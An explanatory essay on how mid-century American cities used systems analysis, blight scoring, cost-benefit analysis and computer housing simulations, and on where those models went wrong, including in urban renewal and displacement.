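# What mid-century quantitative urban policy models got wrong

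## Why American cities turned to mathematical models

Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, American governments began using scoring schemes, cost-benefit analysis, optimisation and computer simulation to decide which city neighbourhoods to clear, where to build roads and which fire companies to close. Much of this work was called systems analysis, the comparison of policy options by modelling their costs and effects. It had developed in military planning and reached city halls when its practitioners wanted new customers and mayors were short of money and solutions. Some of the models helped, others went unused, and critics blame a few for lasting damage to the places they described. The critics disagree about whether the cause was bad goals, bad data, too much faith in the output, or officials who had already made up their minds.

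### From submarine hunting to budgets

Operations research, the parent of systems analysis, took shape in the Second World War, when scientists applied mathematics to tactical problems. The mathematical physicist B. O. Koopman derived general laws of search effectiveness. According to Green and Kolesar's *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004), these laws led to a breakthrough in deploying forces against submarines. After the war, businesses and civilian agencies adopted the approach and added techniques such as linear programming (finding the best mix of activities within fixed limits) and queuing theory (working out how long people or jobs wait for service).

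The Air Force set up the RAND Corporation as an autonomous research organisation in 1948 to help it choose weapons. RAND's mathematicians and economists developed what they called systems analysis, a combination of modelling, simulation, game theory and cost-benefit analysis, which tests whether a project's gains, measured in money, exceed its losses. Operations research suits problems where everyone knows what counts as success. Systems analysis differed mainly in that its goals were less settled. Charles Hitch, one of its founders, wrote in 1960 that RAND had never undertaken a major study with satisfactory objectives available at the start. *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (Hoos, 1967) singled out his remark as important for anyone planning to use the method on public affairs. Some practitioners thought discovering the goal was the whole purpose of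 a study, an approach that is workable for a single general but much harder to apply when the client is a city.

Computers made the larger calculations feasible. Highway planners were ahead because they had developed most of their forecasting methods between 1945 and 1955 and could move them onto computers as soon as these became available. The planner Britton Harris gave this account in the Highway Research Board's *Urban Development Models* (1968), the proceedings of a June 1967 conference of model-builders and their federal funders at Dartmouth College. Land-use models came later, at first as an accessory to the transport studies, which had the funding.

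Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, then brought RAND's methods into the Pentagon's budget. Under his planning-programming-budgeting system, officials stated their goals, projected costs over several years and compared different ways of reaching the same goal. In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the whole federal government to adopt the system, calling it "a very new and a very revolutionary system". The housing agency struggled to apply it. According to Von Hoffman's *Into the Wild Blue Yonder* (2011), William Ross, the official in charge there, estimated the costs of the various housing programmes but could not express their benefits in comparable numbers. He eventually published his scheme in an economics journal with a plea for help.

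### Sellers, buyers and federal money

Defence companies turned to cities as their military work declined. *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (Weidenbaum, 1969) dates the shift to cuts in missile orders in 1963–64. The Defense Department's share of aerospace companies' sales fell from 77 per cent in 1961 to 54 per cent in 1966. The companies had done badly selling consumer products such as aluminium canoes and stainless-steel coffins, and they concluded that their real skill was managing complicated projects for governments. *How Cold War military analysis and New Deal resource analysis shaped cities* (Dizikes, 2015) describes research by the historian Jennifer Light, who found that RAND's researchers also feared a drop in military and space funding. RAND opened a department for urban work in 1966, and in 1968 it formed a partnership with New York that became the New York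 City-RAND Institute.

City governments were willing buyers because their middle-class taxpayers were leaving, demand for services was rising, and newly organised employees and neighbourhood groups could block changes they disliked. Peter Szanton, the first president of the New York institute, described this period in *Not Well Advised* (1981). State and local spending rose from $30 billion in 1954 to $206 billion in 1974, from 8 to almost 15 per cent of national output. Demand still grew faster than income, so mayors also looked for ways to do more with less. John Lindsay, who took office in New York in 1966, cut the number of agencies reporting to him from 50 to 12 and hired about fifty analysts and administrators.

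The federal government supplied much of the money and required plans in return. The Housing Act of 1949 subsidised cities that cleared run-down districts for redevelopment. The Housing Act of 1954 widened the effort from clearance to renewal, required each city to submit a "workable program" against blight, and paid part of the cost of local planning through Section 701. From 1959 the Community Renewal Program funded renewal plans for whole cities, and San Francisco and Pittsburgh spent some of that money on computer simulations of housing. The highway act of 1956 financed the Interstate system, and the act of 1962 made continuing planning a condition of federal road money in urban areas of more than 50,000 people. By 1967, according to Edward Holmes of the federal Bureau of Public Roads, only two states lacked the required process, and neither had a city that large.

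These rules created demand for models but not much capacity to judge them. The Dartmouth conference concluded that tying research to live planning studies kept it close to real decisions but left it underfunded, with little continuity between projects. It also found that local agencies had too few staff who could run even fairly simple models. Szanton noticed a related problem in university work for cities. When a foundation or federal agency paid, nobody was sure who the client was. It was often unclear who should decide what a model was for.

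### The vocabulary, with a clinic as the example

Suppose a city can afford one clinic and has two possible sites, one in the north and one in the centre.

| District | Residents counted | Minutes to northern site | Minutes to central site |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Centre | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| South | 2,000 | 30 | 15 |

A *model* is a simplified description of how things relate. The model here is a single rule that multiplies each district's residents by their travel time, adds up the results and divides by the total population. (A *simulation model* is a computer program that steps such a description through time under different policies, for example by adding new residents each year.) The *objective* is the quantity the city wants to raise, lower or equalise. The best site depends on the objective, even when the arithmetic is correct. The northern site has the lower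 average journey, at 11 minutes against 13, while the central site has the shorter journey for the worst-off district, at 15 minutes against 30.

A clinic's purpose is to improve health. Travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of that outcome. The proxy fails for a resident who lives five minutes away but works whenever the clinic is open.

The travel times probably come from a model too, say distance divided by an assumed speed. *Calibration* means adjusting that speed until the calculated times fit recorded journeys. *Validation* means checking the result against journeys not used in the adjustment. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them had practical consequences. Holmes told the Dartmouth conference that sceptical highway officials had accepted travel models because planners could show them reproducing existing traffic. That is a reasonable first check,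 but weak evidence about traffic twenty years later, after the new roads have changed where people live. In summarizing the conference, Harris set a harder standard, testing models over time and in different cities, but admitted that the data for it did not yet exist.

Finally, the *system boundary* separates what a model represents from what it treats as outside or fixed. The clinic model holds population and bus routes constant. If the new clinic drives the south's only private doctor out of business, the calculation leaves out that loss because it falls outside the boundary.

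### Three suspected faults and a rival explanation

*Objective misspecification* is a failure caused by a stated objective that omits or misweights what the policy is meant to achieve. Suppose southern residents are older and need the clinic twice as often as everyone else. Counting visits instead of residents doubles the southern district's weight, and the central site becomes the better choice, at 13.3 minutes per visit against 14.2. The city had accurate data on where people lived, but it minimised the average time per resident instead of per visit.

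A *data blind spot* is a failure caused by people, places or effects being missing from the data or measured badly. Suppose instead that need is equal everywhere but the count missed 2,000 lodgers in the south. Correcting the count produces the same figures, 13.3 and 14.2. Two different faults can therefore lead to the same wrong site, and no one can tell from the bad decision alone which fault caused it.

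*Institutional overtrust* means giving a model's output more weight than its tested accuracy warrants. If earlier checks had shown these averages to be off by four minutes in either direction, a two-minute gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. A council that treated it as decisive would be making a mistake of its own, separate from any error in the model.

The rival explanation is the *model as justification*, in which a city uses a model to defend a decision it has already made on other grounds. Perhaps the mayor promised the northern site to a landowner before the counting began. The model could then have real faults that had no effect on where the clinic went.

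A counterfactual test helps to separate these explanations for each city model: would the decision or the harm have changed if this one fault had been corrected and all else left alone? For example, omitting the lodgers mattered if including them would have led the council to choose the centre, but not if the mayor would then have found another argument for the north. For overtrust, the corrected case is one in which officials gave the output only as much weight as its past accuracy justified.

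Nobody can rerun a city, so the test depends on evidence such as memos, the timing of announcements and what officials did when a model's results were unwelcome. Sometimes either of two faults would have been enough to produce the decision. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither looks like a cause until one imagines correcting both. Correcting a fault can also reduce the harm without changing the decision. For example, a better count might leave the clinic in the north but persuade the city to run a bus from the south.

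### The moon argument and the California contracts

Expectations in the 1960s were very high. Green and Kolesar, who both worked in the field, remember commentators seriously asking why a country that could land a man on the moon could not fix its social problems. Governor Edmund Brown of California suggested that the same know-how could help Dad get to work on time. Ross told the Dartmouth conference that research firms had been promising his department they would predict every trip in "Gotham City", and everything else that happened there, if they had enough money, data and computing power.

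Some well-placed federal officials doubted that the models would work. Robert Weaver, the federal housing chief, warned Vice-President Humphrey in 1965 that methods suited to "closed systems" such as weapons production might fail in cities, where individual choices about where to live could invalidate an analyst's assumptions. He still supported further research, and a year later he called for a technological push like the one behind space and weapons. Charles Zwick of the Bureau of the Budget said at Dartmouth that he knew of no ready-made model he could use to settle the airport and highway decisions in front of him. He expected models to be more useful for research and teaching than for forecasting.

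Two months before the first moon landing, Thomas Paine, then running NASA, called the moon argument a non sequitur in *Space-Age Management and City Administration* (Paine, 1969). NASA could set measurable goals and test its products against well-understood natural laws, he pointed out, while cities had vague goals that their residents fought over and no comparable theory to guide them. Paine still thought some of NASA's management experience would carry over. That seems fair, because his objection counts against treating a whole city as one engineering project but has much less force against using engineering methods for a narrower task, such as scheduling garbage trucks.

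California had already hired aerospace companies to study public problems. In late 1964 and early 1965 the state, worried about its missile industry, awarded four study contracts of about $100,000 each. Lockheed studied a statewide information system, North American Aviation studied transport, and Aerojet-General studied both crime and waste management. A welfare study followed. Confidence in the industry was so high that the president of one aerospace company described a system for warning an army of germ warfare as basically no different from one for controlling juvenile delinquency.

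Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley working partly on a NASA grant, watched the studies as they happened, and by May 1967 she had raised all four of the explanations above. On objectives, she argued that "whose cost" and "whose benefit" were matters of interpretation, which analysts settled quietly when they chose which alternatives and variables to include. On data, she saw engineers gather whatever was available, relevant or not, and misread some of it. On trust, she reported that programmers' old warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out" had become "Garbage In, Gospel Out". She also thought officials could benefit from a study whatever its quality, because it protected them from charges of delay and lent "scientific" support to a plan they already favoured, and they could shelve it if the results were awkward.

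Hoos wrote while the work was still under way and called firm conclusions premature. She described the political uses as a general pattern and did not tie them to particular decisions. She also allowed for a more ordinary explanation, poor workmanship. Some contractors gave titles such as "chief of socio-economic studies" to staff whose knowledge of the subject came, at best, from an undergraduate minor. The waste and transport studies, where engineers had relevant experience, went better than the others.

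Weidenbaum found opinion divided two years later. Critics complained of bad data, political naivety and too much engineering, while another analyst, John Gilmore, judged the studies successful. All four studies had recommended follow-on programmes costing at least $1 million a year, and by April 1969 California had carried out none of them. The counterfactual test is therefore of little use here, because better objectives or data would have improved the reports, but the state was not acting on their main proposals. The $440,000 California spent on the studies and related consulting did help bring in about $1 million of federal money for five more systems studies. *California four cities program, 1971* describes a later, different arrangement, in which aerospace companies sent senior engineers from 1971 to work inside the governments of Anaheim, Fresno, Pasadena and San Jose as science advisers.

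## Urban renewal: scoring blight and counting costs and benefits

Slum clearance relied on simpler calculations than those in the systems studies California bought from its aerospace companies. Health inspectors scored the condition of housing, city officials compared what a district cost the city with the taxes collected there, and a federal formula set how the cost of clearance was divided. Economists began weighing a renewal project's full costs against its benefits only around 1960, more than ten years after the federal programme began.

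### Penalty points for bad housing

The housing committee of the American Public Health Association wanted cities to measure slum conditions instead of relying on general impressions. Inspectors visited every building, and every home in it, with a printed form and recorded whether families shared a toilet, whether there was a bath, how many people lived in the home and how far the structure had decayed. Each defect carried penalty points, so a higher score meant worse housing. One total covered the building and its facilities, and another covered crowding and services.

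Twichell, Emery and Solow (1942), in *An Appraisal Technique for Urban Problem Areas*, tried the method on a run-down district of 849 homes in a Connecticut city. They sorted 14 of its blocks into three groups by average physical penalty.

| Group | Average penalty | Range of block averages | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 24–36 | Demolish a few of the worst buildings and repair others |
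| B | 53 | 43–59 | Repair would probably not pay for most substandard buildings |
| C | 81 | 72–96 | Demolish completely |

What happened to the blocks depended on their location as well as their scores. Those in group A were repairable, but they were scattered among worse ones, and the whole district lay between a railroad and the main business street. After what they described as a "cursory review" of the surroundings, Twichell and colleagues judged the area unsuitable for housing and recommended that any repairs fit its conversion to other uses, so a family could lose a repairable home because of where it was.

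Black families lived in about 30 per cent of the district's homes. The median physical penalty was 67 points for their homes and 34 for those of white families. Rent did not explain the gap, since the medians were 63 and 24 among homes renting for $20 to $25 a month. The committee took this as evidence of need and called for public or other low-rent housing for Black residents. But a programme aimed at the homes with the highest penalty scores would displace Black families most often. The committee estimated that 80 per cent of the district's Black families lived in homes that perhaps only demolition could remedy.

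The committee expected cities to use such scores to choose clearance sites. It also wanted demolition to proceed only as fast as new or repaired housing became available for the displaced families. That condition was separate from the score, so a city could adopt the scoring system while neglecting rehousing. The score also counted only defects. Inspectors noted the rent, but a home earned no credit for being cheap, close to work or near relatives.

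The method spread slowly. The association published it for general use in 1945, and the Public Health Service began work on housing in 1948 and took over the training. Herbert Rogers, one of the service's engineers, counted 41 people from 25 cities and a few state and federal offices who completed the course in its first two and a half years. Almost 1,200 cities eventually had renewal projects, and some of them used quicker substitutes. The Portland City Planning Commission's *A Portland Residential Blight Analysis* scored the whole city by census tract from nine indices because planners needed a quick appraisal. The Housing Act of 1949 did not define blight, so a city could choose its own measure or rely on its officials' judgement.

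### What a slum cost the city

Officials who cared more about the budget than about sanitation could use another kind of study, which compared the taxes a district paid with what the city spent there on police, fire protection, schools, hospitals and relief. In an early example from 1934, Robert Navin found that Cleveland spent several times more on one slum than it collected there in taxes. Advocates of clearance could use such findings to present demolition as a way for the city to stop losing money.

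The gap between spending and taxes is a poor estimate of what clearance would save. Suppose a city collects $200,000 a year in taxes from a district and spends $500,000 on services there. Schools, relief and hospital care account for $350,000, and the families will need these wherever they live. Another $100,000 pays for a fire station and police patrols that will continue after the rebuilding. The remaining $50,000 goes to fires and inspections due to the old buildings. Clearing the district would save the city only that $50,000 a year, although the gap is $300,000.

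If the families leave for a neighbouring town, the city saves more, but the town pays for their schools. New buildings may also bring in more tax than the old ones did. Some of that revenue is a real gain, but some may come from shops that would otherwise have opened a mile away. The studies could accurately describe where a city spent its money and still mislead officials about what would happen after the buildings were demolished.

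### How the federal formula divided the bill

City treasurers cared most about a project's net cost, which was the cost of buying and clearing the site minus what the city received when it sold the land to a developer. If a city spent $9 million on a site and sold it for $3 million, the net cost, or *write-down*, was $6 million. *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* (Collins and Shester, 2011) explains that the 1949 Act offered cities two-thirds of this amount, and in some cases three-quarters. With the two-thirds grant, the city in this example would pay $2 million and federal taxpayers would pay $4 million.

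This rule was workable for sharing expenditure, but it was not a test of whether a project was worth doing. It used only the prices in the local agency's accounts, so if a displaced tenant paid more rent afterwards, the net project cost stayed the same. The grant also made projects look much cheaper to a city than they were to the country, since the city gained if local benefits exceeded a third of the net cost.

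Even the prices cities paid for property were doubtful measures of its value. Owners were legally entitled to fair market value, but if they and the city could not agree on a price, the case went to court, which was expensive for both sides. *Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* reports evidence from urban renewal that owners of low-valued properties received less than market value and owners of high-valued ones received more. The recorded cost of clearance in poor districts was therefore probably too low, even without counting tenants' losses.

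### Why neighbouring owners let buildings decay

Davis and Whinston's *The Economics of Urban Renewal* gave the standard economic explanation of why private owners might not redevelop even when it was worthwhile. A building's rent depends partly on the buildings around it, so an owner who rebuilds improves the street for everyone but collects only part of the benefit.

Their example has two owners, each with an old building and enough money in bonds to replace it. The table shows the average return each would earn on buildings and bonds together, with Owner I's figure first.

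| | Owner II invests | Owner II does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner I invests** | 7%, 7% | 3%, 10% |
| **Owner I does not** | 10%, 3% | 4%, 4% |

If Owner II rebuilds, Owner I can raise rents without spending anything and earn 10 per cent, instead of the 7 per cent from rebuilding too. If Owner II does nothing, Owner I earns 4 per cent by also doing nothing, against 3 per cent for rebuilding beside a shabby neighbour. Doing nothing is better for Owner I in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Owner II. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner's best individual choice leaves both earning 4 per cent when they could have earned 7 if both rebuilt.

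Two owners could agree to rebuild, but fifty would find it harder. A developer could try to buy the whole block, but some owners might hold out for a very high price, or refuse to sell so that they could enjoy the improved street. The developer might then give up. A public agency with the power of compulsory purchase can force those owners to sell.

Davis and Whinston's argument required returns to fall in roughly this pattern, which they did not expect of all urban property. They defined an area as blighted only if owners acting separately would not redevelop it, coordination would lead them to do so, and the benefits would exceed the costs. This definition was very different from a penalty score. A block in fair repair could qualify as blighted if its owners were all waiting for each other to redevelop. A block with terrible plumbing might fail all the health committee's standards and still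 be the most valuable use of the land, because poor tenants wanted cheap rooms near their jobs.

They measured benefits by changes in property prices and set aside the question of who received them, arguing that income could be redistributed more efficiently by other means. Setting that question aside is reasonable if somebody does compensate the losers. Otherwise the measure is badly suited to tenants, who own no property whose price would reflect their losses.

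### Real gains and shifts of value

Rothenberg (1967), in *Economic evaluation of urban renewal*, built a fuller framework that covered the gains from coordinating neighbouring owners, the effects of changing the housing stock and the reduction in the social costs of slum living. He discussed governmental profits and subsidies between governments in a separate chapter. This separation matters because a project can enrich one group or government without making the country any better off.

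A gain is real if people end up with something they would otherwise have lacked. Fewer fires are a real gain, and so is a street that becomes more pleasant because its owners rebuild together. A federal grant is only a transfer from national taxpayers to the city. A rise in land prices can combine a real gain with a transfer. Land prices rise around a new shopping centre partly because the area is better and partly because customers have stopped going to older shops elsewhere, where land prices fall. If a landlord charges more for an unchanged flat because clearance has made cheap housing scarce, the increase is a transfer from the tenant.

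Suppose the project in the earlier example, with its $6 million write-down, raises the value of nearby land by $5 million and saves the city $2 million in services, counted over the project's life. Only the increase in nearby land counts, because the price the developer paid already reflects the value of the site itself. The benefits are $7 million and the cost is $6 million, so the project shows a gain of $1 million.

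Now suppose the project displaces 1,000 households and each loses $2,000 through higher rent, moving costs and the time spent finding a home. That adds $2 million to the costs, and the project loses $1 million. The break-even figure is $1,000 per household, so the result depends on a number that the local agency had no reason to collect. If $2 million of the increase in land values merely moved from other streets, the project loses $1 million even without counting the displaced households' losses.

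Nathaniel Lichfield, a British planner who set out his method in 1960, thought an evaluation should go further than a single total. His *planning balance sheet* listed the groups that would carry out a scheme and those that would live with its results, and showed what each gained and lost. He used money where he could and physical quantities or descriptions where he could not. A balance sheet for the example, with the land gains taken as real, would look like this.

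| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Nearby landowners | +$5m |
| City budget ($2m saved, $2m local share) | $0 |
| Federal taxpayers | −$4m |
| Displaced households | −$2m |
| Total | −$1m |

The landowners have good reason to support the project, and the mayor can say it costs the city nothing. People in the city gain $3 million overall, even after subtracting the displaced households' losses, but the country as a whole is worse off. An analyst who reported only the national total would miss why such a project might go ahead anyway. One weakness of the balance sheet is that someone still has to decide how much a landowner's dollar should count against a displaced tenant's.

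### Most of the clearance came first

These methods came too late to guide most of the programme. Davis and Whinston published their article in *Urban Renewal* (1961), a law-journal symposium, twelve years after the Housing Act and three years after Boston took over its West End, the most studied clearance site in the country. Rothenberg's book came out in 1967. Collins and Shester report that by the end of June 1966, approved projects had cleared or were due to clear over 400,000 homes, requiring more than 300,000 families to move.

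The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Long-Run Consequences of Urban Renewal in the United States* puts the number of households displaced by 1971 at about 500,000, though it notes that estimates vary. Together, the two counts suggest that around three-fifths of this displacement was already in approved plans when Rothenberg's book was published. The fraction is rough because the earlier count includes families who had not yet moved.

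Local agencies could have made their own cost-benefit studies sooner, and a few may have done so, but the approval process gave them little reason to. According to Collins and Shester, an agency identified a blighted area, held public hearings and obtained approval from the city government and then from the federal housing agency. They list land use, streets, help for displaced residents and businesses, and cost estimates among the contents of its detailed plan, but not estimates of the benefits. As mentioned earlier, William Ross had difficulty putting the benefits of housing programmes into comparable numbers, which suggests that federal officials could not have supplied such estimates in the mid-1960s either.

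Analysis could come late even after the textbooks were available. *Cost Benefit Analysis of Downtown Renewal in Troy New York* was written after demolition for a downtown project there began in 1973.

So formal cost-benefit analysis cannot have caused most of the harm that critics attribute to renewal. The subsidy formula is a more plausible contributor, because it applied from the start and changed what a project cost the people deciding on it. An earlier test based only on property values might have stopped some projects where demand for the land was weak, but the example above would have passed. Stopping a project like that would have required an analysis that counted the displaced households and officials who were willing to act on the result.

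### What displaced households lost

The West End shows how much the cost-benefit accounts could leave out. *The Long-Run Implications of Slum Clearance* (LaVoice, 2019) reports that clearance there displaced over 2,000 Jewish and Italian families and replaced their homes with fewer than 500 upper-middle-class apartments in high-rise buildings. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the neighbourhood for about eight months before the demolition. In *The Urban Villagers* (1962), he described a working-class district with low rents and close family ties, which its residents did not regard as a slum.

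Marc Fried, a psychologist, interviewed the same residents before the move and about two years after it. Of 250 women, 26 per cent still felt sad or depressed about the move at the second interview, and another 20 per cent had felt that way for six months to two years. Of 316 men, 38 per cent reported long-term grief. Fried had no comparison group from a similar neighbourhood that was not demolished, so some of these people might have been unhappy anyway. But he asked specifically about the loss of the West End, and too many people reported grief to dismiss them as a few unusually attached residents.

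Chester Hartman, who worked on the same research programme, rated 41 per cent of the families' West End homes as good, compared with 73 per cent of the homes they moved to. Median rent rose by 73 per cent, from $41 to $71 a month. Most families got decent housing, as the planners had promised, but a large minority already had it, and the families had not chosen to pay more rent.

National figures show the same mixture of higher rents and better homes, though the changes were smaller. *Uncompensated Nonconstruction Costs Which Urban Highways and Urban Renewal Impose* (Downs, 1970) cites a Census Bureau survey of more than 2,100 relocated households. Most renters paid more after the move, and the median share of income spent on rent rose from 25.1 to 27.7 per cent. They also moved to somewhat better and slightly larger homes. Downs thought it hard to separate the extra cost forced on these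 families from the price of better housing, but he had little doubt that some of the increase was a loss, because people who had chosen to spend less on housing and more on other things could no longer do so.

Owners could lose more money than tenants. A survey of 112 displaced owner-occupiers in Baltimore found that the government paid them $5,700 on average, and that comparable homes cost them about $3,000 more than that. The shortfall was $2,500 for white households and $3,900 for nonwhite ones. The average shortfall is well above the $1,000 per household at which the hypothetical project breaks even. Nearly 59 per cent of displaced households, however, did not own their homes, and when Downs wrote, they received nothing except, in some states, moving costs.

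Downs listed 22 kinds of uncompensated loss from renewal and highways, which took homes in much the same way. Some fell on people who never moved. For example, tenants elsewhere faced more competition for cheap housing, and owners near a planned site might be unable to sell at a reasonable price during years of delay. Other losses were easy to overlook because of how poor families bought homes. If a family buying on an instalment contract did not yet hold the title, the government could pay the seller and leave the family with neither the house nor the money.

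A follow-up of families moved from Southwest Washington gives some idea of the longer-term effects. Their housing had improved. But according to The Southwester, a local newspaper, 62 per cent of household heads were not working after the move, compared with 52 per cent before, and half of the respondents had more money worries. Some household heads had presumably just reached retirement age, so the ten-point rise overstates the effect of relocation. Residents did complain, however, that they now lived too far from work.

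Clearance disproportionately affected nonwhite families. They made up about 54 per cent of the families whom approved projects had moved or planned to move by mid-1966, while the average city in Collins and Shester's sample had been 9 per cent nonwhite in 1950. Worse housing explains part of the difference, as one would expect from the Connecticut scores. But LaVoice (2024) found that among blighted neighbourhoods, those with a high share of Black residents were twice as likely to be cleared as white ones; an earlier draft estimated two to three times.

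That is fairly strong evidence that physical condition was not the only thing guiding the choice of sites, but it is not conclusive, because the comparison relies on neighbourhood measures such as housing values and incomes. The Connecticut inspectors had found much worse conditions in Black families' homes at the same rent, so census figures may miss some real differences in the buildings. Those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

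### Why cities could gain while poor neighbourhoods lost

For decades, nearly everything written about urban renewal was critical, and much of it rested on single neighbourhoods. The economists Collins and Shester studied whole cities instead, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2013. Simply comparing cities that received more money with those that received less would mislead, because struggling cities may have sought more renewal money and then kept struggling for other reasons. Collins and Shester therefore needed to find cities that had received less money for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

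Collins and Shester used differences in state law to estimate the effects of urban renewal grants. A city could not take part in the programme until its state had passed a law allowing it to acquire land for private redevelopment. Many states acted within a year or two of 1949, but Idaho, Utah and Wyoming waited until 1965. Each additional year of eligibility brought a city about $10 more in grants per resident. Collins and Shester compared 458 cities, adjusting for their differences in 1950, and estimated that an extra $100 of grants per resident raised median property values in 1980 by 6.9 per cent and median family income by 2.4 per cent. The median city received $122 per resident. The estimated effects on employment and poverty were favourable but imprecise.

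The economists tested whether states that acted early were simply doing better overall by looking at about 1,500 rural counties, since the early states' rural areas should then have done better too. They found no such pattern. Their results for cities were similar when they used only the delays caused by court rulings in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. They also checked whether cities had raised their averages by driving out the poor. More renewal money did not reduce a city's Black share of residents or noticeably raise its average schooling, and it seems to have increased the total population.

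LaVoice studied urban renewal within cities. There was no systematic record of where the projects were, so she located about 200 of them in 28 large cities and matched them to census tracts, which are roughly the size of a neighbourhood. She compared cleared tracts with similar slums in cities that had taken little part in the programme. In the cleared tracts, population density fell by 13 per cent, housing density by 12 per cent and the Black share of residents by 16 per cent. Median rents rose by 24 per cent and median incomes by 18 per cent.

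These findings are compatible. Suppose 1,000 poor families leave a cleared tract for other parts of the city, and 1,000 richer families who already lived in the city take their place. Average income rises sharply in the tract but does not change in the city. If the project also attracts investment, the city average rises too, even though the families who left are paying more rent. City-level property values add to the difference because the figure Collins and Shester used covers owner-occupied homes, so it reflects the gains of people who kept a house and provides little evidence about tenants.

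The evidence for city-wide gains has other limits. What Works Growth's *How to evaluate estate renewal* points out that poor households might have left a city altogether and been replaced by richer ones of similar ethnicity and schooling, which the checks for displacement would not detect. When Collins and Shester repeated their analysis for counties, they found weak benefits. They accepted that central cities might have drawn activity from the surrounding areas, in which case some of the gain would be value shifted from those areas. They also warned that their figures did not measure social return, since local property values do not reflect the losses of displaced people.

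LaVoice's conclusion that renewal made poor households worse off rests partly on the assumptions of a theoretical model, in which clearing cheap housing always harms the households with the lowest incomes. The measured changes in rents do support the conclusion, since rents seem to have risen across low-income neighbourhoods within a city, including those that were not cleared, as one would expect if clearance had made cheap housing scarcer.

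Neither study follows the displaced people. Census tables cover whoever lives in a place on the day of the count, so a family that left the West End in 1958 is no longer in its figures and is counted, unidentified, in another tract or town. The Russell Sage Foundation has funded a project to trace where residents of 1950s renewal areas went and how long they lived.

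## The San Francisco and Pittsburgh housing simulations

In the early 1960s San Francisco and Pittsburgh spent federal Community Renewal money on computer programs that they hoped would simulate each city's whole housing market. Before clearing a district, a planner might want to know whether its residents could find other homes and what would happen to rents elsewhere, and answering those questions requires some account of the whole market.

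San Francisco's City Planning Commission hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The firm's *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) ran to 393 pages, and its technical paper on the model followed in January 1966. The firm also turned the project into a book, *Community renewal programming* (1966). In Pittsburgh, the University of Pittsburgh and CONSAD Research Corporation did the modelling for the city's planning department.

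The San Francisco program was supposed to let officials try out policies before paying for them. They could enter a schedule of zoning changes, public housing, rent subsidies or mortgage guarantees. The computer would then forecast, for each two-year period, how many homes owners would build and demolish, the condition and rents of the rest, and how many would stand empty.

### How the San Francisco model matched households to homes

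Ira Lowry, a RAND researcher who had built a model of the Pittsburgh region, described the program in detail in the Highway Research Board's conference volume. The program started from an inventory of the city's households, sorted into 114 types by size, stage of family life, race and income, and an inventory of its homes, sorted by structure, tenure, number of rooms, physical condition and type of neighbourhood. The second inventory allowed for more than 1,100 kinds of home, though some did not exist in the city. The program counted homes in "fracts", two-acre parcels that each held one kind of housing and belonged to a district about the size of a census tract. A fract was a bookkeeping unit, and its homes did not have to be next to each other.

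Each household type had a range of rents its members would pay and a list of 50 kinds of housing in order of preference. At the start of every two-year period, the user supplied a new forecast of the number of households of each type, and the program tried to house them all. The richest households chose first, taking the highest-ranked housing they could afford. The next richest chose from what was left.

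A made-up example with four households and four homes shows what happened next. Home A rents for $110 a month, B for $85, C for $60 and D, which is run-down, for $50. The second household prefers C to B, and the third prefers B to D. The example leaves out the minimum rents.

| Household | Most it will pay | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120 | A | A |
| Second | $90 | C | C |
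| Third | $70 | D | B, now $70 |
| Fourth | $40 | No home | No home, or D with a $10 subsidy |

In the first period, B is empty and the poorest household has nowhere to live. The program treated such mismatches as market signals. The owner of an empty home could change the rent, alter the building or demolish it, and the modelers wrote rules for choosing the most profitable response. B's owner cuts the rent to $70, so the third household moves there and D becomes free. A subsidy of $10 a month would let the poorest household take D immediately. Without it, the household must wait for D's owner to cut the rent to $40, and if that does not cover the owner's costs, the owner may demolish D instead.

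At the end of each period, the program recorded the new rents, the construction and demolition, and the ageing of the buildings, and the next period began with the updated stock. A rent subsidy raised what households could pay. Zoning, public housing and mortgage guarantees mainly affected what owners and the city could supply.

The preference lists were a weak point. They reflected, in a complicated way, how often each type of household had occupied each type of home in 1960. But where people live depends on what they can pay as well as what they like. Lowry pointed out that the program treated the lists as pure preferences and then applied the rent limits separately. Similarly, if landlords had kept Black families out of certain neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would rank low on Black households' lists, and the program could keep reproducing the exclusion as if it were a preference.

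The program also had almost no geography. A household chose a kind of housing, and chance decided which fract it went to. Britton Harris noted that the San Francisco study was unusual in leaving out transport cost, location and accessibility (how easily people can reach jobs and other destinations). Lowry thought this mattered less in such a compact city, and adding accessibility would have complicated preference lists that were already ambiguous. But the omission was more serious for studying clearance, because displaced families could end up far from work, as some had in Washington.

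The program also could not follow those families. It gave each period's households no previous address, and Lowry found that the model's builders had been vague about what happened to households that failed to find a home. Even a perfectly accurate run could not have shown the Planning Commission where the residents of a cleared block had gone.

### Jobs, homes and shops in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's modellers focused on location. They started from Lowry's earlier model, which divided the region into mile-square tracts and took as given the location of "basic" jobs, those serving customers outside the region. It spread households among the tracts according to how easily they could reach work, up to a maximum density. It then placed shops and schools where they could reach customers, assigned homes to their workers, and repeated the calculation until the numbers settled.

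Suppose 1,000 steelworkers bring 1,000 households, and every ten households need two shop or school workers, each with a household of their own. The first round adds 200 households, the next adds 40 and the one after that adds 8, so the total settles at 1,250. Lowry's version treated all households as alike. It described a single balanced arrangement, not tied to any date, and left out how the region might get there.

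John Crecine developed a version with time periods, which became a key part of Pittsburgh's renewal simulation. He argued in *A Dynamic Model of Urban Structure* that a city's mistakes are hard to correct. A shopping centre on a bad site stays there and attracts houses and roads. He therefore allowed only some households and land uses to move in each period. He also divided households into several types, separated white-collar from blue-collar basic jobs, and added zoning limits and the attractions of particular neighbourhoods.

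Crecine made these changes so that planners could ask more useful questions, such as how new jobs at the edge of the city compare with new jobs in the centre, or which groups gain from a change in transport. If the household types included race, planners could give nonwhite households the same location behaviour as white ones to estimate the effect of segregation. This is a sensible use for a simulation, since no city can run the experiment, but it requires good evidence on how each group chooses where to live.

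### Forecasts nobody could check

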